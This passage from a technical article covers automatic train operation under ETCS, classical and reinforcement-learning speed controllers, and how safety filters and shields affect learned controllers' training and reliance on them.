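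ATO checks its profiles for missing entries, impossible lengths and outdated versions. It also checks that the next balises ETCS expects are on the planned route. None of these checks compares the slopes or speed limits in the ATO data with those in ETCS. If the ATO data show a limit of 120 km/h where ETCS has 100, the error doesn't make the train unsafe, because ATO must still obey the ETCS limit. But ATO will have planned the journey around a speed it cannot use, so the train may brake needlessly or arrive late.

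### Interventions on trains that are already braking

ATO engineers at the Czech company AŽD found a problem with this arrangement when they asked their ETCS colleagues what would happen if a train braked gently and steadily, with only part of its brake force, and was going to stop about 30 metres short of its target. Marek reports that the first analysis confirmed their concern that ETCS could intervene even though the train was already braking enough.

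The company's example is a 673-metre freight train weighing 1,215 tonnes. It approaches the end of its authority at 100 km/h and uses 37% of its full service brake, which slows it at 0.266 m/s². It would stop 32 metres before the end.

AŽD traced the problem to two assumptions in the braking calculation. The first was the fixed brake build-up time, which Baseline 4 removed through change request CR1344. CR1385 concerns the second, that a braking train holds its speed while the emergency brake builds up.

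To illustrate the remaining assumption, suppose ATO slows the example passenger train at a steady 0.6 m/s² so that it will stop exactly at the target, and leave out the release speed. When the train has slowed to 90 km/h, it needs all of the remaining 521 metres to stop at that rate. ETCS calculates that an emergency stop would take 90 metres at constant speed while the brakes build up, then about 430 metres of braking. This total has reached the distance left, so ETCS commands the emergency brake.

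ATO can avoid this by planning to stop at least 23 metres before the target. That is easy on open line but awkward where a platform lies close to the end of the authority, or where a long freight train has to pull up to the end so that its last wagons clear the points. Marek notes that railways can work around the problem with a release speed or by letting the driver override the end of the authority, but both reduce ETCS supervision.

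Under CR1385, ETCS would use the train's measured deceleration to move its limits closer to the target while the train was braking hard enough. Marek expects this to increase capacity and probably safety, since railways would need the workarounds less often. The difficult case is a controller that releases the brakes just after ETCS has moved its limits closer. Any new calculation must leave enough distance for ETCS to detect the loss of braking and for the emergency brake to build up. Otherwise the train's safety would depend partly on ATO, which the present assumption avoids.

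AŽD began this work in 2018, and in September 2024 Marek still listed CR1385 as under discussion. Until it is adopted, engineers who write or train a controller have to allow for a limit that a train can reach even when it is braking adequately.

### The safety bag, Simplex and run-time assurance

Railway engineers had put simple checkers, which they call safety bags, around complicated programs before anyone proposed learned train controllers. A safety bag runs separately from the main program and only has to ensure that the program's actions are safe, even if they are not the best or the intended ones.

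A well-known example is Elektra, an Austrian interlocking from the 1980s. An interlocking controls points and signals so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. In Elektra, one program computes the commands, and a second program, written separately as a set of safety rules, checks them. A command takes effect only if it passes this check.

Unlike this kind of safety bag, ETCS supervises the train's movement and never checks ATO's traction and brake commands. A bad command can therefore take effect before ETCS reacts, so the braking calculation needs a margin for the delay. But ETCS also protects against faults in the equipment that carries out the commands, such as a motor that keeps pulling after ATO has commanded it to stop.

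The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, is a closer match. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system within the region from which the simple one could still recover it. When the system nears the edge of that region, a monitor switches control to the simple controller. On a train, ATO is the complex controller, the EBI limit marks the edge of the region, and the emergency brake acts as the simple controller.

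Aviation engineers call the same approach run-time assurance, and ASTM International published a standard for it in 2017. The American F-16 fighter has a related system that guards against flying into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

A train's fallback is to stop. The emergency brake needs no steering, and a brake can hold the train once it is standing still. Stopping in the wrong place can cause harm, but to show that the fallback keeps a train within its authority, engineers mainly have to show that the train has enough distance left to stop. An aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying, using a manoeuvre that suits its speed, its attitude and the terrain, and somebody or something still has to fly and land it afterwards.

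## What a learned speed controller optimises and what it has gained

A train can keep to its limits and its timetable in many ways, some of which use far more energy than others. Researchers had worked out what the lowest-energy run looks like long before anyone trained a neural network to find it, so a learned controller has to compete with a good mathematical solution as well as with human drivers.

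### The classical solution

Ning, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for High-Speed Train Trajectory Optimization*, trace the theory to 1968, when Ichikawa treated driving on level track as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost. The starting point is an equation for how a train's speed v changes with its position x:

dv/dx = [p·F − D(v) − G(x)] / (ρ·m·v)

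F is the largest force available from the motors or, with a negative sign, from the brakes, and p is the fraction of it in use. D is the rolling and air resistance, which rises with speed, and G is the effect of slopes, curves and tunnels. m is the train's mass, and ρ is a factor slightly above 1 that allows for the energy stored in rotating wheels and motors.

Ichikawa solved the problem with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every run using the least traction energy must meet. At each point of the journey, the principle gives the traction energy that a little extra speed would save later. If this saving is greater than the energy needed to gain the speed, the train should use full traction. If it is smaller, the train should coast, and if the two are equal, it should hold its speed. Near a stop, extra speed does harm, so the train should brake fully. The optimal run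 therefore consists of full traction, cruising, coasting and full braking, and the remaining problem is to find the points where the train should switch between them.

Slopes and changing speed limits make those points hard to find. Later mathematicians, including Howlett and Albrecht, worked out how to calculate the points on steep track and proved that each such problem has only one best solution. Ning and colleagues mention that the product Energymiser uses this work to advise drivers.

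The suburban train in the earlier example, which coasted for 2.2 of its three kilometres, was driving in this way. Suppose it weighs 200 tonnes, accelerates at 0.8 m/s², loses 0.03 m/s² to resistance and brakes at 0.6 m/s². Ignoring losses in the motors and any energy recovered in braking, four ways of making the trip compare as follows:

| Run | Time | Traction energy |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 100 km/h, hold it, brake | 149 s | 25.4 kWh |
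| Accelerate to 85 km/h, hold it, brake | 161 s | 19.7 kWh |
| Accelerate to 90 km/h, coast, brake | 161 s | 18.0 kWh |
| Accelerate to 80 km/h, coast, brake | 176 s | 14.2 kWh |

With twelve or thirteen seconds of slack in the timetable, a train that coasts uses 29% less energy. Holding a lower speed would achieve more than three quarters of that saving, and the controller's skill accounts for the remaining 1.7 kWh. A controller that arrives a few seconds later than its competitor can therefore look more efficient without driving any better.

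On a line with several speed limits, the controller also has to divide the spare time among the stretches. Ning and colleagues use a rule that slows the fastest stretches first, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. As an invented example, suppose a high-speed train has 30 seconds to spare over two six-kilometre stretches, which it could cover at averages of 216 and 180 km/h. Slowing to an average of 180 km/h on the first stretch uses 20 seconds. The rule then splits the other ten seconds equally between the two stretches, so the train averages about 173 km/h on both.

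If the motors return energy to the supply when the train brakes, coasting saves less energy, so the train should start coasting later and brake from a higher speed. Ning and colleagues leave this effect out.

### Why researchers turned to learning

A program that calculates the switching points needs the traction and braking forces at each speed, the train's mass and resistance, every slope and speed limit, and the running time. ETCS supplies the slopes and limits, but the number of passengers, the wind and the exact response of the motors vary from trip to trip.

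A common way to do the calculation is dynamic programming. The program divides the possible positions, speeds and times into a grid and works back from the destination, storing the lowest-energy way to finish from each grid point. Every step relies on a model's prediction of the train's next speed, so errors in the model carry through to the result. Sophia University's *リカレント強化学習により都市鉄道の省エネルギーな速度制御を実現* (2026), a Japanese press release about a learned controller for urban trains, gives this dependence on an accurate model as the main argument for learning. When conditions change, a model-based controller must repeat its optimisation or perform worse.

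Ning and colleagues were more concerned with how quickly a speed profile can be computed, because a delayed train needs a new one at once when a dispatcher changes its schedule. They trained a network in advance on simulated runs. It could then produce an optimised profile for a realistic high-speed line within seconds, even when running times and line conditions differed from those in training.

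Their network only plans the speed, and another component has to follow the plan. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023) surveys earlier work by other researchers, who train a network to issue the traction and braking commands directly, or combine learning with an expert system or past driving experience to correct the commands.

### Driving as a reinforcement learning problem

Before reinforcement learning can begin, the designer has to define a state, an action and a reward.

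The state is what the controller receives at each step, which at a minimum is the train's position, its speed and the time left. The action is a number from −1 to 1, where −1 means full service braking, 0 means coasting and 1 means full traction. The reward is the score for each step. A simple version is:

reward = −(w₁ × energy used) − (w₂ × jerk)

and at the end of the run the program also subtracts w₃ × seconds late. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which standing passengers feel as a lurch. The designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

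At each step, the controller picks an action, the simulator computes the new state from the equation of motion, and the training program records the reward. The program then adjusts the network to increase the total reward for the whole run.

The weights determine what counts as good driving. The runs in the table can be scored against a timetable of 161 seconds, with one point lost per kilowatt-hour. If each second of lateness loses another 0.1 points, the punctual run, which coasts from 90 km/h, scores −18.0. The run that coasts from 80 km/h arrives 15 seconds late and scores −14.2 − 1.5, or −15.7, so training would produce a controller that is late every time. At 0.5 points per second, the late run scores −21.7 and the punctual run scores higher. For this train, the preference changes at about 0.3 points per second, and below that some lateness always scores better.

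Jerk is penalised in the same way. If each change of command loses 0.1 points, a run that saves 0.5 kWh through ten extra changes scores half a point lower. Designers often add a penalty for speeding too, but it only subtracts points, so a controller might still score higher by speeding.

In *Enhanced intelligent train operation algorithms for metro train*, Huang, Lai and colleagues judge metro driving by safety, punctuality, energy, comfort and stopping accuracy. They took some of their driving rules from experienced drivers, such as coasting between traction and braking, and choosing the next driving mode early enough that the protection system does not have to act.

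The task is hard partly because the penalty for lateness comes only at the end of the run, perhaps 160 choices after the one that made the train late. Many methods therefore train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward from any state, so that the controller gets feedback at every step.

The other difficulty is that position, speed and time left don't fully describe the train. Two trains can match on all three while one has its brakes half applied from a command a second ago, so the same new command will affect them differently. The controller can tell the two apart only if it has some record of what happened before.

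### A controller with memory

Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake of Sophia University in Tokyo built a controller that keeps such a record and described it in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Railway Speed Control*, which the journal IEEE Access published online in March 2026. The university released the figures below.

The controller receives six numbers: the distance to the station, the time left, the train's speed, the current speed limit, the distance to the next change of limit and the limit after that. It outputs a continuous traction or braking command. A recurrent long short-term memory network carries information from one step to the next, so the controller can account for slopes, inertia and slow-acting brakes, which the six numbers don't measure directly. The training method, soft actor-critic, pairs the controller with a critic and also rewards the controller for varying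 its actions, so it doesn't settle on one way of driving too early.

Before the reinforcement learning began, Lyu and Miyatake trained the network to imitate example runs, which is called behaviour cloning. Sophia University's English announcement, *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework*, describes these runs as expert driving. They came from a dynamic programming calculation, so the researchers still needed an accurate model of the train and line during training, whereas a conventional controller needs one in service.

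The controller's safety filter checks every command against the speed limit, the distance needed to brake, and what the motors and brakes can do. The university describes the network and filter as one system, so the results don't show how well the network would drive alone.

The main test used a simulated section about two kilometres long, with a top speed of 80 km/h and a target time of 140 seconds. The first 300 metres fall at 1.8%, the middle is level and the last 300 metres rise at 1.8%. This profile helps save energy because the initial drop of 5.4 metres would bring a freely rolling train to about 37 km/h, and the final climb removes the same amount of energy when the train has to stop.

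| Method | What it relies on while driving | Energy | Excess over dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | A complete model of train and line | 13.63 kWh | – |
| Dynamic programming with predictive control | A precalculated profile and a model for following it | 14.12 kWh | 4% |
| Learned controller with memory | The trained network and the filter | 15.18 kWh | 11% |
| Learned controller without memory | A trained network | 26.58 kWh | 95% |

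The learned controller reproduced the classical pattern of accelerating, coasting and braking, but it used 7.5% more energy than the conventional combination in the second row. The conventional methods had an exact model of the train, so learning had the least to offer in this test. Its expected advantage is on trains that differ from the model. Lyu and Miyatake list tests with varying train parameters, sensor noise and random changes of speed limit as future work, so they have not yet measured the benefit that motivated the project.

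The small differences in the table also need to be read with care, because the methods had the same target time but the university doesn't give their actual arrival times. In the suburban example, each second of slack saved about 0.3 kWh, so arriving three or four seconds later could save as much energy as the gap between the second and third rows.

The controller without memory used 75% more energy than the one with memory, although both had imitated the same kind of example runs. No plausible difference in arrival time would explain the gap. The university attributes it to memory, which may be right, but memory should matter less on a single fixed section, where the network can already infer the slope from the distance to the station. Poorer training of the simpler network could account for part of the difference.

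Lyu and Miyatake also compared their controller with four widely used learning methods: deep deterministic policy gradient, proximal policy optimisation, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, and ordinary soft actor-critic. According to Sophia University, the new controller learned faster and performed better than all four, which were less stable and used more energy. The university gives no energy figures for these comparisons. A version with memory but without the example runs eventually reached about the same reward as the full controller, so the imitation mainly made training shorter and steadier.

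### Real data and real trains

Lyu and Miyatake tested their controller only in simulation. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of some other learned controllers, because papers often refer to a real line when they mean its data.

*Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta-ATO, a controller designed to adapt as a train wears. An ATO tuned for new brakes may treat old ones roughly, and experts have to readjust it from time to time. Meta-ATO uses meta-learning, in which a program trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. One part of the system builds a simulator from a small amount of operating data. Another uses reinforcement learning to set the control parameters and choose when the train switches between driving modes.

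Liu and colleagues state that they successfully applied Meta-ATO to the "real-world case" of Xi'an Metro Line 9, and report a comfortable ride, precise stopping and low energy use. This isn't good evidence of a field trial, because their abstract describes a simulator and mentions no test train. The controller may have driven trains in Xi'an, but it could equally have run only in a simulator built with data from the line.

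The second meaning has precedents. *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested learned controllers in simulation with field data from the Yizhuang Line of the Beijing Subway, and Huang and colleagues later did the same. Such data make the slopes, limits and running times realistic. But the simulated train still follows its equations exactly, and the response of real brakes and motors is what a controller trained in simulation is most likely to get wrong.

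Meta-learning may help with a known weakness of learned controllers. Zhang and Wang point out in *Fast Adaption by Policy Deviation Integral Meta-reinforcement Learning* that controllers trained for a single journey are poorly suited to high-speed railways, where conditions change quickly. The adaptability researchers hope for thus depends on how varied the training was.

*基于元强化学习的列车智能驾驶快速适应优化研究* (徐, 孟 and colleagues, 2025) studied controllers that have to cope with changed schedules and temporary speed limits. Its meta-learning controller used 1.4% to 6.1% less energy than three other learning methods and needed 29% to 52% as many training iterations. These figures only compare learning methods with each other, so they don't show what a railway would save by replacing its existing ATO.

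### Optimisers already in service

Railways have used optimising speed controllers at scale for years, most visibly on North American freight trains. Trip Optimizer, made by the American company Wabtec, works much like a conventional ATO. Wabtec describes a planner that calculates a fuel-saving speed profile from the train's weight and length, a track database, satellite positions and speed restrictions. A regulator follows the plan using the throttle and the dynamic brake, which slows the train through its motors. The system optimises with a model, and nothing Wabtec describes involves training.

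Wabtec's *Powering Sustainable Rail* says that the system at first controlled only the throttle and later gained control of the dynamic brake. It prompts the crew to apply or release the air brakes, which act on the whole train. Wabtec's *Digital Core and Analytics TripOptimizer* says that the product also works with positive train control and revises its plan when signals or restrictions change. So an optimising controller with rules that engineers can read is already in everyday use under a separate protection system.

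TR News' *Trip Optimizer* (2013) reported that the system saved 3% to 17% of fuel in tests and that nearly 2,000 locomotives were equipped with it. Trains' *Wabtec’s Trip Optimizer surpasses the billion-mile mark* reported that it had run for more than a billion miles by early 2024, and quoted the company as saying that the US Environmental Protection Agency certifies a 10% cut in emissions. These savings are presumably relative to crews driving by hand. A learned controller would have to improve on the optimiser, which leaves much less to gain.

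Metros can also save energy with their existing ATO. *自動列車運転装置を活用した最適省エネルギー列車ダイヤの実証試験* (2019) describes a Japanese demonstration in which engineers used conventional ATO to test a timetable with optimised running times. They had already used spare time in the schedule for coasting.

It is harder to establish whether any metro carries passengers with a trained component in its ATO. In their 2025 paper *A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control*, Xie and Yang wrote that the use of AI in this field was "still in its infancy", but they also described many AI techniques as widely adopted. Their review ranges from fault prediction to timetabling, so neither remark settles the question for speed control.

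In China, operators have introduced automatic driving on some of the world's heaviest trains. CGTN's *China's first intelligent heavy-haul train route officially begins* (2019) reported that the first such train entered operation on the Shenmu–Shuozhou Railway in October 2019. In September 2024, a 10,800-tonne train with 108 wagons ran without a driver for two and a half hours and stopped where planned. China Daily projected that wider use of the technology would cut energy use by 2.9% and raise average speed by 1.7 km/h. Newsgd's *Record-breaking smart train convoy transforms heavy freight transport* reported that seven 5,000-tonne coal trains ran as a coordinated convoy in a trial on the Baotou–Shenmu Railway in December 2025.

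These trains ran on real track, where most learned controllers have not been tested, but the reports don't describe how the driving software chooses its commands. They call the trains "intelligent", which can refer to many features other than learned speed control. In 2024, Global Times listed a mode for rain and snow, satellite positioning, obstacle detection and remote driving among the intelligent driving technology on the Baotou–Shenmu line. A railway could install all of these around a speed controller that engineers had written entirely by hand.

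## Safety filters in training, and controllers that come to depend on them

When ETCS stops a train, it keeps the passengers safe but wastes time and energy. At 80 km/h, the 200-tonne suburban train in the earlier example has about 14 kWh of kinetic energy. If the emergency brake stops it between stations, the motors have to supply that energy again. Coasting saved the same train 1.7 kWh compared with holding a lower speed, so one needless stop cancels the savings from eight such trips. Designers therefore often put a safety filter between the controller and the train to keep interventions rare.

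A controller in training needs a filter even more, because it learns partly by trying random commands. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that random exploration conflicts with guaranteed safety, so researchers mostly train such controllers in simulation. She considers safe real-world training promising because no simulation fully matches reality. On a real train, an exploring controller without a filter would probably cause automatic train protection to intervene repeatedly.

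### Penalties, replacements and masks

Many designers have subtracted points for speeding. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, a 2023 preprint by Zicong Zhao, lists eleven earlier studies of learned train control. Four of them rely on a penalty, and two make the train brake. Zhao objects that a penalty works only if its weight is right, and that designers can find the right weight only by running simulations. For example, if a controller loses 0.5 points for each second of lateness, a late train that runs 10% over the limit for ten seconds gains about one second, or 0.5 points. Ignoring energy use, speeding therefore raises its score unless the penalty is more than 0.05 points per second of speeding.

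A filter acts on the controller's command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. A shield is a filter that a program computes in advance from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the surroundings. It should forbid a command only if that command could endanger safety. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe commands to choose from, which is also known as masking. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the command if it is unsafe.

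Suppose a train is close to its limit, only commands from full braking (−1) to 30% traction (0.3) are safe, and the network outputs 0.8. A post-posed shield might replace this with coasting or full braking. Projection picks the nearest safe command, 0.3. A mask can rescale the network's output range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.3], which turns 0.8 into 0.17.

All of these filters have to account for speed limits further along the track. A train that brakes at 0.6 m/s² needs about 410 metres to slow from 100 to 60 km/h. If the filter checked only the current limit, it would still allow 100 km/h at 300 metres from a 60 km/h restriction, where the service brake could no longer slow the train in time.

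Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate each command's risk, which is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the controller gives that command and then acts as safely as possible. Their shield allows commands up to a chosen risk, which is 5% within 15 steps in one example. That is far too high for train protection, so a shield with this setting could reduce interventions but could not replace ETCS. They report that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom used shields because the tools were awkward and someone has to write a formal model of the surroundings. Their software deals with the awkward tools. Writing the model should be easier for trains than for most vehicles, since a train moves along one line and its limits are known in advance.

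### SSA-DRL on Chengdu Line 17

Zhao's preprint is an early attempt to apply a shield to metro driving and then make the controller less dependent on it. The method, SSA-DRL, adds a shield, a search tree and an additional learner to an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhao, Xun and colleagues later published it in a journal as *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (2025), but the figures below come from the preprint.

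The shield's rules are in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". In Zhao's example for a line with a limit of 120 km/h, the speed must always stay between 1 and 119 km/h, and the train must coast between accelerating and braking.

When the shield rejects a command, the program uses a search tree to look for the best replacement. It simulates one step with each safe command, then runs the network from the resulting states to generate further commands, discarding any that the shield rejects. The search stops at the next training update, at most five steps away, because the network may behave differently after that. Each branch's score is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the average score of the branches that follow it. If coasting has a reward of −1 and the branches that follow average −5, it scores −5.5. If the same figures for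 gentle braking are −2 and −3, it scores −4.7, so the train brakes gently.

Zhao added the third part, a second network, because a controller behind a plain shield never learns to avoid unsafe commands and so always needs the shield. The second network trains on the complete runs with the highest scores and learns to reproduce their commands, including the safe replacements. After training, it can drive the train. Zhao was also concerned that a permanently active shield's calculations might take longer than the control cycle, typically 200 milliseconds, but most calculations in the tests took less than 20 milliseconds.

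The simulation ran a 338-tonne train over eight sections of Chengdu Line 17 in both directions, 16 runs in all. Zhao tried two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and compared SSA-DRL against a plain shield for each. The train never exceeded the speed limit under SSA-DRL.

On the first five sections, controllers trained with a plain shield still needed an average of 18 to 136 overrides per run after training. SSA-DRL needed at most 0.14 with SAC, and between 0.2 and 24 with DDPG. Over all 16 runs, the average numbers of overrides work out as follows:

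| Controller | During training | After training | Range after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shield, SAC | 39 | 41 | 18–104 |
| Plain shield, DDPG | 51 | 61 | 19–136 |
| SSA-DRL, SAC | 18 | 0.09 | 0–0.34 |
| SSA-DRL, DDPG | 24 | 10 | 0.2–27 |

With a plain shield, the controllers needed at least as many overrides after hundreds of practice runs as they had during training, so they had not learned to stay within the limits on their own.

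SSA-DRL almost eliminated overrides with SAC, but its results with DDPG were uneven, and on one run it needed 18.6 overrides compared with 18.8 for the plain shield. The experiment changed both the search tree and the additional learner at once, so their contributions can't be separated. The additional learner is the more likely reason for the drop in overrides after training, since it learns directly from the corrected commands.

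### The noise test

Zhao also took controllers trained on the eighth section and ran them on the other seven, which raised the question of how to recognise a network that no longer works. The network's last step limits its output to between −1 and 1, and on an unfamiliar line the output may stick at one end. If it sticks at −1, the train brakes constantly and never arrives, so the fault is obvious. If it sticks at 1, the train accelerates until the shield slows it down, then accelerates again, and may well reach the next station without ever speeding.

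In the noise test, Zhao replaced the network with a constant command of full traction, which left all speed control to the overrides, and counted them. There were 102 on the first section in the up direction, compared with 48 for the transferred DDPG controller, so the DDPG controller was doing at least some of the driving. Checking only that the train completed the journey without overspeeding would not have distinguished the two.

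These counts may also explain why DDPG did poorly with a plain shield. In ten of the fourteen runs that have both figures, the trained controller's overrides were within 10% of the number for constant full traction, and in four of those the numbers were identical (35, 38, 34 and 66). Many of these networks were probably stuck at full traction while the shield was controlling the speed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the noise test used the search tree as well as the shield. If this explanation is right, SSA-DRL's improvement with DDPG is mostly an improvement on controllers that didn't work.

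A low override count can also be misleading. The transferred SAC controllers needed no overrides on any of the seven sections, but one took 500 seconds to finish a run scheduled for 259. A transferred DDPG controller needed 38 overrides, fewer than the 143 in the noise test, but took 1,147 seconds instead of 276. A slow train rarely comes near a speed limit, so override counts mean little unless the train also keeps to its timetable.

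### Slower trains and the energy claim

Zhao concludes that SSA-DRL uses less traction energy than the line's actual operation. On the first run, for example, the SAC version used 29 kWh, compared with 52 kWh in the reference figures. But the simulated train took 136 seconds on average, while the schedule allows 86. With that much extra time, almost any controller would save a lot of energy.

Nearly all the results have the same problem. The 16 runs, each with two learning algorithms, give 32 average times, and 30 of them are slower than the schedule. Five of the averages exceed the 30-second margin Zhao allowed.

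Of the two cases that kept to time, one used 19% more energy than the reference and the other used 66% less. Driving skill doesn't convincingly explain such a wide spread. The reference figures are also doubtful, because they are the same for the last three sections (63 kWh in one direction and 48 kWh in the other) although the scheduled times there range from 105 to 172 seconds. The study is useful as evidence about overrides, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the energy a railway would save.

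### Why training doesn't remove the overrides

The reward in SSA-DRL has terms for energy, punctuality and comfort, but none for overrides. Suppose the train is at its limit and the filter replaces every traction command with coasting. The train then coasts whether the network outputs full traction or coasting, and the reward is the same, so training does not favor the coasting output.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the reward in such a system as

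r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

where s is the state, a is the network's command and φ(s, a) is the command that the filter lets through. Any two commands that the filter turns into the same one have the same reward and the same consequences. While the train is pulling away, full traction is often the best command, and nothing in the reward discourages the network from continuing with it at the limit.

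An override can still lower the score indirectly. If the filter always responds with full braking, the train loses speed and later uses energy to regain it, so training favours commands that don't trigger the filter. Searching for the best replacement command, as SSA-DRL does, reduces the loss in score and so weakens the incentive to avoid overrides.

The clearest recent measurement of dependence on a safety filter comes from robotics. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal. Some trained with a filter, some with a penalty for unsafe commands and some with both. The team then tested the controllers in 1,000 random layouts, running those trained with a filter both with and without it.

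| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The controller trained with the filter alone did worse, once the filter was removed, than one trained without any protection. It had presumably never hit anything in training, so it had no experience of the consequences of a collision. The task is much simpler than driving a train and involves steering, so the percentages won't carry over to railways. But the cause is the same as in Zhao's plain-shield controllers, so a railway should expect some dependence whenever the reward ignores overrides.

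### The case for leaving the filter in place

Dependence on a filter need not make the driving worse. Oh and colleagues proved that a controller trained and used with the same perfect filter, one that stops every unsafe command and leaves every safe one alone, can do as well in the long run as the best controller that always acts safely. The best safe controller never triggers such a filter, so it remains available to the training program and scores the same with the filter as without it. No controller inside the filter can beat it, because only safe commands reach the vehicle.

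The theorem covers the network and the filter together, so it allows a network that depends on the filter at every step, as long as the resulting motion is good. It also assumes that the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change over time, but a train's brakes wear and its adhesion varies with the weather.

Oh and colleagues trained controllers on simulated driving tasks with a filter that checked each command by simulating what would follow. They recorded no safety violations during training, and the trained controllers performed as well as unfiltered ones or better. But they also cite earlier findings that a controller designed without regard to its filter may keep triggering it, making the vehicle's motion chatter. On a train, passengers would feel this as repeated lurches between traction and braking.

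Recent work on robots takes the same approach. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to reach a touchdown line past an opponent, and kept the same safety filter on during and after training. In simulation, their controllers beat eight others that had learned safety and the game together. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task reward and keeps the filter in place after training.

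### Ways to reduce dependence

The most direct remedy is to subtract reward for each override. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of learning from overrides, using five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated drone. On the drone, the main test, a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest overrides, whether the filter replaced unsafe commands or projected them. Yang and colleagues made their penalty larger the further the filter had to move the command, so the network could also learn how wrong each command was.

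The weight on overrides still matters, as it does with a penalty for speeding. Over two kilometres, a train at 95 km/h takes 3.8 seconds longer than one at 100. If the penalty is 0.5 points per second of lateness and 0.1 per override, a late train gains 1.9 points by running at the limit of 100. A controller that runs at the limit with 18 overrides would then score higher in training than one that stays 5 km/h below it and needs none. With a much larger weight, the controller might stay so far below the limit that the train is always late. But a badly chosen weight here makes the journey slower or less comfortable, not less safe, because the filter still stops unsafe commands.

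Another remedy is to learn from the replacement command. In Zhao's algorithm as published, the main network's training data pair its rejected command with the result of the replacement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against training the critic this way, because it attributes results to commands that the vehicle never carried out. Recording the replacement command instead makes the data accurate but leaves out any direct evidence that the rejected command was bad. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the replacement helped when the filter used projection but reduced performance when it replaced commands outright. Zhao's additional learner imitates the corrected commands, so it also learns what to do in place of the rejected ones.

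With masking there are no overrides to count, since the network can choose only safe commands. It can still depend on the mask, though. It has only ever chosen from safe commands, so its behaviour if the mask failed is hard to predict. Krasowski and colleagues also found that masking performed worse on average than replacement, but their mask for continuous commands was simple, and a train has only a single command to restrict.

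S-PPO, a railway method, falls between masking and replacement. Its controller chooses among full traction, cruising, coasting and full braking using probabilities from a network. If the choice would take the train over the speed limit, the program removes it and draws again from the rest. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and only full traction is unsafe. The probability of cruising is then 0.15 from the first draw plus 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from the second, a total of 0.5. A mask that removed full traction from the start would also give 0.5, so the train behaves identically under both methods, but S-PPO also records how often the first draw was unsafe.

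In a simulation of a two-kilometre section of Beijing's Yizhuang Line, S-PPO used 21.1 kWh, compared with 22.3 kWh for the same learning algorithm with a speeding penalty and no filter. Both journeys took within a tenth of a second of the planned 130 seconds, so this saving of about 5% is a much fairer comparison than Zhao's. Both controllers were learned, though, so the result doesn't show how S-PPO compares with conventional ATO.

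S-PPO made five or fewer unsafe choices in 44% of its training runs, compared with only 12% for the unfiltered version. Part of that gap may arise because the unfiltered version left the train where it was after an unsafe choice and tried again, so it could make the same mistake several times in one place. S-PPO still made more than five unsafe choices, out of roughly 73 per run, in most of its training runs. Its reward contains no term for overrides, so little in training pushed that number towards zero.

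For a train, the sensible course is to penalise overrides in training and still keep the filter in service. The filter can be a simple cap calculated from ETCS data, and engineers can check that cap far more easily than the network. They should run the network without the filter in simulation, and compare its overrides and running times with those of a constant full-traction command. Published results often omit such a test. Lyu and Miyatake, for instance, evaluated their network and filter as one system.

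The test matters because filters can fail or change. The filter normally has no safety rating, and a railway may have to revise it when a new version of ETCS changes the limits. If the filter stopped working, a controller that didn't depend on it would drive much as before. One that had learned to command full traction and wait for a correction would run into the ETCS limit on every trip until somebody found the fault.

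## Proving that an envelope keeps the train safe

Retraining a speed controller changes the network's weights, so any proof about the old network no longer applies. It is more practical to prove that the envelope around the controller is safe. For each state of the train, the envelope contains the commands after which the train can still stop in time. Suppose a proof shows that the train stays within its movement authority whichever of these commands it gets. If a safety filter blocks every other command, the result holds for a rule-based controller, a neural network and even a program that picks commands at random.

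### The model and its two conditions

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, illustrate the idea with a train model of only six quantities. The train is at position p with speed v, and its authority ends at e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B. The controller picks one, and the choice stands until the next decision, at most T seconds later. The train is safe as long as e − p > 0.

A train that brakes immediately needs a distance of v²/2B to stop, so it can stay safe only if

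e − p > v²/2B

This condition is the invariant. If it holds at the start and every permitted command preserves it, it holds forever.

Braking at rate B keeps the distance left larger than the stopping distance, v²/2B. At speed v, the distance left shrinks at v metres per second. Because the speed falls at B, the stopping distance shrinks at v × B/B, which is also v metres per second. The difference between the two distances therefore stays constant until the train stops.

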